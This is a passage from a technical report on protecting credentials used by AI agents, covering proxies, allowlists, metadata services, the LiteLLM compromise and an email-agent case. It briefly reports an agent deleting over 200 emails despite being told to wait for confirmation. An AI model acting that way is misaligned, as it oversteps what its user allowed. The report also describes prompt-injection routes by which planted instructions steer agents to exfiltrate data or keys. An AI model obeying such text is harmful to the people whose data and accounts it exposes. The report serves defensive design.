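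The read-only setting covers the whole host, so the agent could read any repository its token allows. An operator can add rules for particular paths, and NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy* includes a policy that gives an agent access to a single repository.

A rule that allows only GET requests can also block reads. GitHub's newer API, which uses the query language GraphQL, receives both reads and writes as POST requests to one path, so a program that reads issues through it would stop working. Allowing POST requests to that path would also let writes through, unless the proxy examined the request body. It is simpler to have the agent use the older API.

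Operators often don't know in advance which requests a job needs. OpenShell has an audit mode that logs violations without blocking them, so an operator can run the job, read the log and then enforce the rules. The trial run should use only trusted content, because the rules don't protect the sandbox until they are enforced.

### Data that leaves through an allowed host

Allowing an agent to reach only listed hosts removes most of the places where a script could send a stolen key. But Anthropic warns that the agent can still send data to any domain on the list, and its sandboxing guide names `github.com` as one broad enough to let data out.

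A host rule limits which services an agent can reach but not which accounts it can use there, because a host name identifies only the service. Many services, including code hosts, package registries and file storage, let anyone register and store data. If an agent follows planted instructions to upload a file to a stranger's account on one of these services, the rule allows the upload as long as the service's host name is permitted.

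A tighter rule can allow only the part of the service that belongs to the operator. Tuttle suggests allowing one storage bucket instead of a whole cloud network. A credential-holding proxy can also help if it replaces whatever credential a request carries. An upload to the stranger's account would then leave the sandbox with the operator's token, which normally can't write there. This doesn't prevent leaks through places where the operator's account can write and strangers can read, such as a public issue.

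A method-and-path rule that permits only reads is better still. A read request's URL can carry a little data, but only to the service, where an attacker would need some way to see it.

### One credential, one destination

A proxy that added its token to every request would be worse than no proxy, because an attacker could obtain the token just by making the agent contact the attacker's server. Each credential therefore needs a rule that names the hosts it may be sent to. Kenney and colleagues tested this restriction by sending requests to unrelated hosts.

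LangChain requires a host name in each rule that adds a header, and it rejects patterns as broad as `*` or `*.com`. Narrower wildcards can still be unsafe. Its git example attaches a GitHub token to `github.com` and every host under it, which is safe only if GitHub controls what all those hosts do with a request. The same pattern would be dangerous on a domain that gives each customer a subdomain.

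The proxy also has to make sure that the name leads to the right server. Code in the sandbox can choose which address it connects to, so the proxy should look up the host itself and check the certificate on its own outgoing connection. If the service redirects to another host and the proxy follows the redirect, the proxy must apply the rule to the new host before it sends the token.

LangChain's rules can limit a credential to certain paths, but the patterns match more paths than they appear to. According to the documentation, `/v1/*` also matches `/v10`. By the same logic, a rule for `/repos/acme/shop/*` would also attach the credential to requests for a repository called `shop-payroll`.

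These path rules determine which requests get the credential, but they don't block requests. One of LangChain's examples attaches a GitHub token to requests for the paths `/repos/*` and `/user`. A request to create a personal repository goes to `/user/repos`, which matches neither pattern, so the proxy forwards it without the token and GitHub rejects it. A request to delete a repository matches because its path begins with `/repos/` and the rule can't check the HTTP method. The proxy would attach the token, and GitHub would delete the repository if the token allowed it.

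### Going around the proxy

The request to `/user/repos` fails only if the agent has no other GitHub credential. If the project folder contains an old token in a `.env` file and the sandbox can connect to GitHub directly, a script can use that token to bypass the proxy's rules and log.

Hartman argues in CB4A that the network should enforce use of the broker rather than rely on the agent's cooperation. An agent under an attacker's control has no reason to send its traffic through the broker voluntarily. Hartman draws on cloud access security brokers, products that companies place between their staff and outside cloud services. Experience with these products showed that relying on software to use the broker voluntarily gives weaker protection than having the network block every other route.

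He suggests three measures. Firewall rules can block the agent from services that the broker covers. A separate process on the network path can check the agent's tokens before forwarding a request. The sandbox's DNS can answer a lookup for the service with the broker's address. The DNS measure is weak on its own because a program that already knows the service's address doesn't need to look it up.

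This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of CB4A. Hartman prefers to give the agent a short-lived token and let it call the service directly, but a firewall that blocked direct calls would block these too. Only the process that checks tokens in outgoing requests clearly fits his preferred model, and it adds back the extra hop he wanted to avoid. His argument for enforcement is sound, but it supports a proxy better than it supports short-lived tokens.

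He also recommends looking for bypasses in the service's own records. If GitHub's audit log shows a call that the broker has no record of, someone has used another route or another credential. This can reveal a theft even when the thief works from a different machine. But an operator learns of a bypass only afterwards, and not every service provides such a log. Hartman accepts that some environments can't enforce the network rules, such as development machines that several people share without containers.

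Current products mostly prevent programs in the sandbox from bypassing the proxy. Vercel's firewall runs on the host and redirects the sandbox's connections and DNS lookups through itself, so even a program with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can't turn it off. In *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, Loganathan (2026) makes the same claim for LangChain's proxy, which doesn't depend on each program respecting its proxy settings. For agents in an ordinary cloud account, Anthropic advises using a private network with no internet gateway and firewall rules that leave only the proxy reachable.

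Forcing all traffic through the proxy doesn't by itself stop a script from using an old token it has found. If the proxy has no rule for a request, it may forward the request unchanged, with the token still in the header. Deleting the token is the better fix, but the operator can also have the proxy replace or remove the credential on every request to the service, or refuse requests that the job doesn't need.

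### Cloud metadata addresses

On a rented cloud machine, a script may be able to get a credential even if nobody has stored one there. The large cloud providers run a metadata service, usually at `169.254.169.254`, which answers only requests from the machine itself. Programs use it to look up the machine's name and network settings. If the operator has given the machine a role, the service also supplies temporary credentials for that role.

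A cloud metadata service gives a program credentials without asking for a password, because the provider takes the request's origin as proof that the program may have them. Ordinary software then conveniently needs no key in its settings. But if code in an agent's sandbox can reach the service's address, it can get the same credentials and use them against any service the role covers. AWS's newer version makes a program request a session token first. This defends against an attacker who can trick a web server into fetching a single address, but it doesn't stop a script in the sandbox, which can make both requests.

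A carelessly built proxy can expose more credentials. It opens connections from its own machine, so if it forwarded a sandbox's request for the metadata address, the reply could contain that machine's credentials. LangChain's proxy refuses to connect to any host that resolves to a private or metadata address, even when the sandbox's network is otherwise open. It has to check the address after the DNS lookup, because an attacker can register a harmless-looking name and point it at `169.254.169.254`.

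An operator who lists blocked addresses by hand can easily miss the metadata service's address, `169.254.169.254`. Docker's example of a policy meant to keep sandboxes away from internal networks and metadata services lists four address ranges, but none of them contains that address. The example relies on Docker's default list to block it.

LangChain also sets an environment variable that keeps Amazon's software from contacting the metadata service. A hostile script can ignore the variable, so it doesn't replace blocking the address. The safest machine for an agent has no role, or a role with almost no permissions, because the metadata service then exposes very little.

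### Does a strict allowlist make the proxy redundant?

For some jobs, a thief has nowhere to send a stolen key if the sandbox can reach only the service the key belongs to. For example, an agent might answer questions from an internal wiki, using a token that can only read pages, in a sandbox that can send only read requests and only to the wiki. Injected code could read the token but could not send it to an outside server. The token would also be of little use inside the sandbox, because the agent can already read the pages.

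The argument weakens as the list grows. A coding agent usually needs a code host, a package registry and a model provider, and outsiders can have accounts on all of them. Anthropic says that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. Keys can also leak in ways that no network rule covers, such as when the agent repeats a script's printed output in an answer.

Relying on an allowlist alone also saves little work in most cases where the list is strong enough to replace a proxy. Those lists mostly have rules on methods and paths, which already require a program outside the sandbox that decrypts requests or makes them itself. Having that program add the key is a small further step. An operator with only a list of hosts would save more work by leaving out the proxy, but such a list leaves the agent more ways to send the key out.

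### Does a proxy make an allowlist redundant?

Loganathan argues against leaving the network open even when the sandbox holds no credentials to steal, calling credentials "only half the network problem". An agent that works on a company's source code or customer email can send them to a stranger, and a proxy that holds the GitHub token won't prevent it. The agent can also download and run hostile packages, or contact internal services that accept requests from any caller on the company's network.

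An open network also makes the proxy less reliable at protecting credentials. The sandbox may contain a credential that the operator forgot, or a service may return a new one in a reply. An allowlist limits where the agent can send such a credential, even if the operator doesn't know it exists.

A proxy can be enough when the agent handles nothing private. An agent that searches the public web and summarises what it finds needs wide reach, because nobody can list in advance the sites it will read. Its only secret may be the key to a search service. The operator can keep that key in a proxy and leave the public internet open, as long as the sandbox can't reach internal or metadata addresses.

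Most other work benefits from using both the proxy and the allowlist. The allowlist has to leave some routes open, and the proxy protects keys on those routes. Data and forgotten keys that the proxy doesn't hold still need the allowlist's protection.

### How Cloudflare and LangChain combine the two

Cloudflare and LangChain both sell sandboxes that limit an agent's reach and insert credentials on the same network path. They divide these two jobs differently, and in both products some combinations of settings protect less than an operator might expect.

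Cloudflare added its current host lists and HTTPS interception in April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). The operator writes JavaScript functions, called outbound handlers, which run on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. According to *Handle outbound traffic*, Cloudflare checks a request against the list of denied hosts first and the list of allowed hosts second. If the request passes both, Cloudflare runs the handler for that host if there is one, and otherwise a general handler for all hosts. If neither exists, the request goes out as long as the host is on the allowed list or internet access is on, as it is by default.

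Because a handler is ordinary code, it can both restrict requests and add the credential. For the agent that reads issues, the operator could write one function for `api.github.com` that adds the token to GET requests to the issues path and refuses all other requests.

LangChain handles most of this with settings instead of code. One setting lists the hosts and ports that the sandbox may reach, and another assigns credentials to requests. Neither setting can block a request based on its method. To do that, the operator has to run a separate service and configure LangChain's proxy to call it on every request to a host. The proxy sends the service the method, path, headers and up to 1 MiB of the body. The service replies with the headers to add, and if it returns an error, the proxy rejects the agent's request.

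| | Cloudflare | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Reach by default | Open | Open, except for organisations on restricted access |
| Limits on hosts | Allowed and denied lists | Allowed or denied list, with ports |
| Limits on methods and paths | In a handler | Through the operator's own service |
| Where a credential may go | The host its handler covers | Hosts, and optionally paths or headers |
| HTTPS decryption | On by default for sandboxes | Mainly for hosts with a credential rule |
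| Traffic other than HTTP | Never reaches a handler; blocked if internet access is off | Host and port rules apply |

LangChain's restricted access is the default for customers without an enterprise contract. It replaces the customer's own list of allowed services with one that LangChain manages, which includes GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic and the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages. This is far safer than an open network, but the list still includes services where a stranger can have an account.

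In a Cloudflare sandbox, a handler for a specific host runs in place of the general handler, so a rule in the general handler does not apply to that host. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) has one example of a general handler that refuses everything except GET requests and another of a host's handler that adds a token. If an operator copied both into one sandbox, the agent could send authenticated write requests to that host. To prevent this, the method check has to be in the handler that adds the token.

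Both products let an operator change the rules while the sandbox runs, so an agent can have wide network access while it installs packages and much less once it starts to read untrusted content. In one example from Cloudflare's announcement, the sandbox copies a repository and installs its dependencies, and then the operator cuts off all HTTP. Another Cloudflare example removes only GitHub's handler after setup. That takes away the token, but with internet access left on, the sandbox can still contact GitHub without a token or with any other token it has found.

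On LangChain, a routine update can accidentally widen the agent's reach. An operator who reuses a sandbox has to send the proxy a new GitHub token whenever the old one expires, and each update replaces the whole configuration. LangChain warns that an update that omits the list of allowed hosts deletes the list. The sandbox can then reach every host name on every port, unless the organisation is on restricted access.

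## Costs and new risks of the proxy

A proxy that serves many agents collects their credentials in one place, so an attacker who takes it over may get all of them, not just those held by a single agent. Hartman lists eleven threats to CB4A and rates only one critical, the compromise of the component that delivers credentials. Posta concedes that his product's database of users' tokens is a new high-value target.

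### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives applications one interface to many language model providers. It can run as a proxy that holds the keys for those providers, and Anthropic lists it among the programs an operator could use to inject credentials. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines running them.

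The attack apparently began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their code and that attackers had tampered with a few days earlier. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, identify three weaknesses that let the attack spread to their company. The build system didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, so it could pick up a tampered copy. All the build steps shared one environment. The long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored there as environment variables, and Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers gained access to these credentials through the scanner.

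According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggests that the attackers then bypassed the build system and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The malicious code looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. In both versions, the code ran when a program loaded the file containing LiteLLM's proxy server. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that version 1.82.8 also ran it whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

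Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It also fits the download count better, since 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 a minute. The number of affected machines is unknown because an automated build may download the package again each time it runs.

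The estimates of what the attackers took are much less reliable. Hartman gives more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities. The news site BleepingComputer, in a report that Fixed Intel copied, gives about 500,000 as the number of times the malware sent data out. Its sources said many of these were duplicates, and it could not confirm the number. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* uses the same figure for people who may have downloaded the update. The 500,000 figure is therefore not a dependable count of victims.

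Mercor, a recruiting company that works with AI developers, confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of firms affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 TB of data from Mercor, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor declined to say whether that claim was connected to the incident or whether anyone had taken customer data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

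Hartman says the incident illustrates "precisely" the danger of collecting long-lived credentials in one process, but the evidence is less direct. The malicious packages stole secrets from any machine that ran them, including a developer's laptop on which some other program had installed LiteLLM. Customers who ran the proxy from LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM says its cloud customers were also unaffected.

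An operator who installed the proxy from PyPI that morning could still have lost every provider key in the proxy's environment. But an agent with its own keys could have lost them in the same way if a package it installed had brought in LiteLLM. A proxy on another machine would have protected the agent's keys. LiteLLM's publishing credentials were exposed because a scanner that didn't need them could read them. Keeping credentials out of an agent's sandbox is meant to prevent the same kind of exposure.

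### Attacks on the proxy itself

A flaw that LiteLLM fixed in April is better evidence that attackers target a proxy for the credentials it stores. Clients identify themselves to the proxy with a key, which the proxy looks up in its database. According to the security company Sysdig, affected versions copied the key directly into the database query. An attacker could therefore use SQL injection, sending a specially written "key" that added their own commands to the query. They didn't need a valid key, because the flaw was in the step that checks keys.

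Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and 7 minutes after the public advisory. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* quotes Sysdig's finding that the requests targeted the three tables with the most valuable secrets, including the stored provider credentials. Sysdig's account doesn't establish that anyone lost a key in these attempts. MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May.

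The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.83.0, the malware-free version LiteLLM released on 30 March to replace the malicious packages.

A credential-holding proxy is particularly exposed to such bugs because it accepts requests from a sandbox where hostile code may be running. Agentgateway, the open-source project behind Posta's product, also had a flaw. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the project has joined, values that an agent passed to a tool could change other parts of the request, including its path and headers. A tool limited to one operation could therefore send a request its developer did not intend.

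Operators also have to choose how quickly to install updates. PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing a new release, so that someone has time to detect malware. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions. But PyPI also warns against delaying security fixes, and operators may have little time to install them, such as the 36 hours in the SQL injection case.

### Protecting the stored credentials

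Hartman's main safeguard in CB4A is to separate the component that approves requests from the one that holds credentials. An attacker who takes over the approving component can't read a credential, although they could approve requests from an agent they also control. An attacker who takes over the credential-holding component can intercept credentials as it uses them. Hartman accepts that this risk can't be removed entirely, but would reduce it by erasing each credential from memory right after use, giving the component no shell and restricting its network access.

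Encrypting the stored tokens helps only if the attacker can't also get the key. Posta compares three arrangements for his company's product, in which a program called the controller stores users' tokens and a separate gateway sends the agents' requests. The controller encrypts each token with a different data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key. To read a token, it must decrypt the data key. Because the master key encrypts only data keys, it can stay in a separate service such as AWS KMS, Amazon's key management service, which encrypts and decrypts on request without releasing the key.

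| Master key | What an attacker who controls the controller can read |
|---|---|
| In a Kubernetes secret that the controller reads when it starts | Every token, even after leaving the system, with no record of the decryptions |
| In AWS KMS, with standing permission for the controller to decrypt | Every token while the attack lasts, but KMS records each request and the operator can withdraw permission |
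| In AWS KMS, with a separate broker's permission for each decryption | Tokens for requests in progress, but not the whole store |

A stolen copy of the database is unreadable on its own in all three arrangements. Posta considers the first unfit for production. He thinks the second is enough for many companies if they set alerts for unusual numbers of decryptions and plant fake tokens that no legitimate program would read.

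The third arrangement works as follows when an agent needs Alice's GitHub token.

1. The gateway receives the agent's request with a token that identifies Alice. It signs a proof that the request is live, which works once and expires after about 30 seconds.
2. The controller finds Alice's encrypted GitHub token and sends the proof and her identity token to the broker.
3. The broker verifies both and applies the operator's policy. If it approves, it asks KMS for a temporary grant that lets the controller decrypt only a data key marked with Alice's identity and GitHub's address.
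4. The controller uses the grant to recover the data key, decrypts the token and gives it to the gateway. KMS refuses if the marks don't match, so the grant can't open Bob's token.
5. The broker cancels the grant.

Neither the broker nor the controller can decrypt a token alone, because the broker has no tokens and the controller can't authorise a decryption. An attacker who controls both can decrypt any user's token, as in the second arrangement. The gateway needs protection too, because it handles each token in readable form when it sends a request. Posta acknowledges that the broker adds delay, more code and another component to secure. He also says that KMS grants stop scaling at some point, and he has proposed a variant to deal with this.

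Another way to limit the damage is to run a separate proxy for each agent or team. Docker's proxy runs on the user's own computer, and Maiti's company planned to run one beside each agent. A proxy that serves one agent holds only that agent's credentials, so credentials become concentrated only when agents share a proxy. With a separate proxy for each team, an attacker would have to break into each one. However, the operator has more copies to update, and if they all run the same software, one bad release or unpatched flaw can expose them all.

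### Delay and outages

Hartman calls the delay from the proxy's extra hop "high" but gives no measurement. Jin and colleagues measured a delay of 0.149 milliseconds for CapSeal, but that excludes network delay. Encryption also takes some time. According to *ADR-0004*, a software project's design record for storing OAuth tokens, calling a key service adds 3 milliseconds per operation, which is negligible beside GitHub calls that take two to five seconds. These figures suggest that the delay would barely affect most agents, but a distant or overloaded proxy could be much slower.

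Outages are a more serious problem, because a failed proxy stops the agent's work even when GitHub and the agent itself are running normally. A proxy that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, on top of the service's own outages. Running a second copy helps with crashes, but both copies need access to the credentials, and a faulty configuration can stop both.

The proxy can also lose the credentials it holds. Posta's controller uses a SQLite database by default and loses everything in it when the controller restarts, so users would have to approve access to GitHub again. He recommends PostgreSQL for serious use. His encryption scheme depends on a stable identifier for each user. If a company changes its login system and the identifiers change, the controller can't decrypt the old tokens and users have to approve access again.

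When part of a security system fails, the system can refuse requests (failing closed) or let them through without the usual checks (failing open). A proxy that has lost its credentials fails closed automatically because it can't authenticate requests. If only its policy check or log is unavailable, it could still send authenticated requests, so the operator has to decide in advance whether it should.

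CB4A mostly fails closed. The exception is when the service that asks people for approval fails: the broker still approves low-risk requests and denies the rest. Because the broker issues nothing when it can't write to its audit log, a full disk on the logging server can stop every agent in the company.

This creates pressure to make exceptions. Suppose a proxy fails while an agent is repairing a production database. The quickest fix is to paste the database password into the agent's environment, and a busy engineer may forget to remove it. Hartman lists undocumented bypasses of this kind as a separate threat. He proposes an official emergency procedure that requires two people and a review afterward. It skips the policy check but still writes to the log, and it expires after 30 minutes by default. Hartman treats the remaining risk as a matter of governance because no technical control can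 make engineers use the procedure.

### Programs that don't work with the proxy

A TLS-terminating proxy works only with programs that trust its certificates and send their traffic through it. Some programs ignore the system's list of trusted certificate authorities and keep their own, so they need separate configuration. The operator has to renew the proxy's certificates before they expire. The operator must also protect the private key of the proxy's certificate authority, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to the sandboxes that trust that authority.

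Some programs ignore the standard proxy settings, as Node.js's `fetch()` does by default. For these, Anthropic suggests redirecting traffic at the network level or using proxychains, a tool that intercepts a program's network calls. Both methods still require the certificate.

Certificate pinning is harder to work around. A program that pins certificates accepts only a particular certificate or key from a service, even if the machine trusts the authority that signed another one. It therefore rejects the proxy's substitute. Unless the program has a setting to turn pinning off, the operator must leave that traffic encrypted, and the proxy can't add a credential to it. Client certificates also complicate the setup. When a service requests one, the proxy has to hold the client's private key and make the connection itself.

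Anthropic describes the traffic-forwarding method as one for HTTP-based services. A database such as PostgreSQL uses its own protocol and checks the password as part of opening the connection, so a proxy has no HTTP header to fill in. Email and SSH also have their own login steps. For these services, the operator needs either a proxy that supports the protocol or a custom tool, such as one that runs a few approved database queries.

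### Unsafe settings

A working proxy can still give an agent too much access if its operator accepts the wrong defaults. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (October 2026) reviews an example, a free, open-source gateway from the company Tuskira. The gateway stores the real credentials and gives each agent a gateway key. With every request, the agent sends this key and the name of a profile, which is a list of tools it may use. The gateway attaches the real credential only after checking that the profile permits the requested tool.

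The check works only if the operator has bound the key to a profile. Otherwise, the caller can name any profile in a request header. Suppose an automated build job needs only a tool for creating tickets, but the same gateway has another profile that can merge code on GitHub. Anyone who steals the job's unbound key can request the second profile, and an attacker who steers the agent could make it do so without stealing the key. Binding the key to the ticket profile would limit both attackers to creating tickets.

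Tuskira's demonstration setup also stores the text of requests to language models and their replies, up to 1 MiB each, for the operator to view in a console. This text contains prompts and source code, and may contain customer records or keys that a script has printed. The log can therefore become a second collection of secrets, possibly with weaker protection than the first. One setting turns this storage off. An operator who wants records for investigations can usually keep the time, agent, tool and result without the full text.

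The demonstration setup's third weakness is that it allows connections to the host machine and to loopback addresses, which programs use to reach other programs on the same machine. These exceptions make local testing easier, but Tuskira tells operators to remove both on any shared system. Otherwise, an agent could use the gateway to reach services that the operator never meant to expose.

A proxy's checks can also miss part of a large request, because many gateways inspect only the first part to avoid using too much memory. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that the gateway must signal to the policy check when part of a request is missing. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to hide a forbidden operation in the uninspected part. Refusing oversized requests is safer, although it will block some legitimate uploads.

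Other mistakes only stop the agent from working, as when Kenney and colleagues' vault sent a key in the wrong part of the request. An operator will usually notice these quickly. But an unbound key causes no error, so to find it the operator has to test something the agent should not be able to do.

### What the layer costs

Most of the setup work comes with the first service put behind a proxy. Once the proxy is running, adding another HTTP service that uses an ordinary token may take only a stored credential, a destination rule and a short test. A service that requires signed requests or uses another protocol can take much more work. Ready-made sandboxes such as Docker's include the proxy and its certificates, so their users avoid much of the initial setup.

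| Cost | When it arises | Available measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the proxy and isolating it from the agents | Once | None found |
| Adding certificates and directing traffic to the proxy | Once, with later renewals | None found |
| Protecting the stored credentials with a key service | Once, plus a fee | $1 a month for the key in one design |
| Preparing for outages and emergencies | Once, with regular tests | No outage rates found |
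| Storing a credential and setting where it may go | For each service | None found |
| Testing that the proxy authenticates the right requests and refuses others | For each service | None found |
| Writing rules for permitted operations, or a custom tool | For each service that needs them | None found |
| Handling pinned certificates, signatures or other protocols | For each service that uses them | None found |
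| Extra delay | On every call | 0.149 ms for local checks and 3 ms for a key service; none found for a proxy across a network |
| Installing updates, reviewing access and protecting logs | Continuously | None found |

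## Combining the criteria

An operator can combine credential sensitivity, tool power and network reach by asking five questions about each capability. The answers determine whether the agent gets direct access, a short-lived token that it holds, a header-adding proxy, a custom tool, or no access. A header-adding proxy is the basic kind of credential-holding proxy, which attaches the credential to requests that the agent composes.

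### The questions in order

1. Does the capability need a credential? If not, the agent can have direct access, within whatever network rules the sandbox already has.
2. Can code that the agent controls read the credential? If the credential is already outside the sandbox, as with many hosted tools, a second proxy would protect nothing. The operator can go straight to the question about operations.
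3. Can a narrow, short-lived token replace the credential? A token is narrow enough if its owner could tolerate a thief having it until it expires, and if it can't create further credentials. The agent can hold such a token. Otherwise, the credential should stay outside the sandbox.
4. Can the operator limit the tool to defined operations? If the method and path are enough to identify the permitted requests, a header-adding proxy with rules for them will do. If the difference lies inside the request, such as the recipient of a payment, the job needs a custom tool. If nobody can list the operations in advance, a header-adding proxy is still possible, but the agent can then do everything the credential authorises.
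5. What can the agent reach, and does it read untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider could have written? If it reads none, the outcome so far stands. If it does, the operator should work out the worst thing a stranger could get the agent to complete. If that is unacceptable, the operator can restrict the operations further, require a person's approval, or refuse access. An agent that holds short-lived tokens might also send each new one to a thief. If the owner couldn't tolerate that, the tokens belong in a proxy.

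Suppose a coding agent has to install packages from its company's private registry. The registry requires a token, which the package manager npm usually reads from `.npmrc`, a file the agent's code can also read. This registry issues only long-lived tokens, so the token should stay outside the sandbox. Downloads are GET requests to one host, so a header-adding proxy can attach the token to those and refuse everything else, including attempts to publish a package. The agent may also run untrusted code, because packages can include scripts that run during installation. With the proxy in place, the worst such a script could do with the registry is download more of the company's packages and send them elsewhere. An allowlist of hosts makes that harder, so the agent should have one in addition to the header-adding proxy.

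No published source sets out this sequence. The order, the test for a narrow token and the link between answers and outcomes are this report's synthesis, but most of the questions have precedents. Posta first asks where the credential is at the moment of the call, then considers sandboxes and network rules. The preference for short-lived tokens comes from Hartman. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, also recommends short-lived credentials where possible, and keeping longer-lived ones "outside of the agent's context window". That last condition is too weak on its own, because a key in an environment variable is outside the context window (the text the model reads) only until a script prints it.

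OpenAI also treats searching tickets, changing records and administering a service as separate grants, even when one connection offers all three. Its guide suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. The last question uses the same measure and also draws on two 2025 papers, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*. Both warn against combining untrusted content with certain kinds of access.

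### When the proxy is unnecessary

An agent that searches an open collection of research papers needs no key, so a proxy has no credential to hold. That changes if the operator adds a key, for instance to get a higher request limit. Even without a key, the agent's search terms may reveal to the service what a confidential project is about.

A hosted tool may already keep the credential away from the agent. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for customers. The service separates the program that calls the model from the sandbox where code runs, and keeps credentials out of the sandbox. Pluto Security considers the credential vault the product's strongest security property, but notes that the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default. A customer who uses the vault doesn't need another proxy for the credentials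 in it. This doesn't apply to a key the customer leaves in a project file, and the customer still has to restrict the sandbox's internet access.

A low-value key with a spending cap can stay in the sandbox because the owner knows the most a thief could spend. The cap must block further calls, not just send a warning. The key also shouldn't give access to stored files or past conversations, and each agent should have its own key so that one theft doesn't stop the other agents.

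A narrow, short-lived token can be enough without a proxy if the service keeps its own audit log. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, and the log records the requests that a proxy would otherwise record. If the main danger is someone reading data, the log has to include reads, which some services don't record. Someone also has to check the log. The operator should know how to revoke the token, because OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a token it has already received.

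Someone who steals the credential for a disposable test account gets nothing the owner would miss, provided the account contains no copied customer data, has no payment method attached, shares no password with a real account and can't contact real people. If a test email account can send real messages, for example, an attacker could use it to send phishing emails in the company's name.

### Eight capabilities

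The table applies the questions to eight common capabilities. The entries are judgements that assume a company with ordinary settings.

| Capability | Credential at risk | Narrow, short-lived replacement? | Defined operations? | Reach and untrusted content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching public papers | None | Not needed | Not needed | Reads strangers' text | Direct access |
| Calling a model API | Long-lived key | Rarely | Yes, by path | Sends what the agent reads to the provider | Header-adding proxy, or a capped key in the sandbox |
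| Opening pull requests | GitHub token | Yes, for one repository and one hour | Yes, by repository and branch | Reads outsiders' issues and code | Short-lived token for public code; custom tool for secret code |
| Reading a production database | Database password | Often | Yes, as approved queries | Reads private data and text that customers wrote | Custom tool |
| Sending email | Mailbox token | Short-lived, but still dangerous | Yes, but the harm is in the recipient and text | Can reach anyone with an address | Custom tool, with approval before sending |
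| Browsing while logged in | Session cookie | Rarely | Rarely | Reads and contacts the open web | Direct access with a limited account; otherwise no access |
| Changing cloud infrastructure | Cloud keys | Short-lived, but often not narrow | Yes, if someone reviews the configuration | May read logs that contain outsiders' text | Custom tool for reviewed changes; no unattended access |
| Installing packages from a private registry | Registry token | Sometimes | Yes, downloads only | Runs code from packages | Header-adding proxy |

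The model key is usually the easiest credential to move to the proxy. Docker notes that most agents need a model key, and a ready-made sandbox may already handle it. A developer without such a sandbox can reasonably rely on a spending cap instead.

Whichever outcome the operator chooses, pull requests also need repository rules that stop the agent from merging them. On GitHub, permission to push a branch also lets a token merge a pull request unless the repository's rules prevent it. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent may fix a bug and open a draft pull request but may not merge it. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent may propose those changes, but the repository's rules stop them from reaching production. Such rules work the same way whether the token is in the sandbox or in a proxy.

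For most entries in the table, the criteria lead to roughly the same conclusion. Email and the production database are harder to judge because some of the criteria make the capability look safe when it isn't.

### Sending email

Suppose an agent sorts a manager's inbox each morning and answers routine messages. The mailbox token is very sensitive even if it expires within an hour, because many services send password resets by email. Willison gives the example of a message that tells the assistant to forward the user's password reset emails to another address and then delete them. Someone who stole the token could request a reset, read the email and take over another account within minutes. The token should therefore stay outside the sandbox.

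Even if the allowlist contains only the mail service, the agent can send private data to anyone, because that service delivers to any address. Tool power and network reach both look low here despite this risk, since sending a message is a single operation and the sandbox may be able to contact only one host. A header-adding proxy would attach the token to any message, whether the manager wanted it or an attacker dictated it.

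A custom tool can restrict who receives the agent's messages. If the agent can reply only to the person who wrote to it, an attacker can still write in, ask for something private, and receive it in the reply. Allowing messages only to colleagues is safer, but then the agent can't answer customers. No simple rule can check whether a message reveals something it shouldn't.

That leaves a person's approval. In *Secure Access Control for AI Agents*, Desai (2026) describes how this works in an agent product from his company, Onyx. An administrator can set each kind of action to run automatically, require approval, or be blocked. When the agent tries to send an email, the proxy holds the request before attaching any credential and shows the user the recipients, subject and text. If nobody answers, the request expires.

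Blocking is useful for actions such as deleting mail, which can go wrong even without an attacker. Desai cites a February 2026 report that an agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of an AI safety director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for confirmation.

People who have to approve many requests may stop reading them. Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can make and enforcing a pause after several approvals in a row. He also suggests sometimes presenting a harmless request as suspicious to check that the approver is paying attention. He gives no test results for these measures, and they would do little for a job that runs while nobody is awake.

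For scheduled jobs, Onyx lets the user approve access to particular apps in advance, and the approval applies only while the job runs. Desai's example is a sales report that the agent posts to Slack at 6 a.m. The time limit doesn't control what the report contains, so an instruction planted in a customer record could still change the report. This risk is tolerable if the agent can post only to a fixed internal channel, but not if it can email any address.

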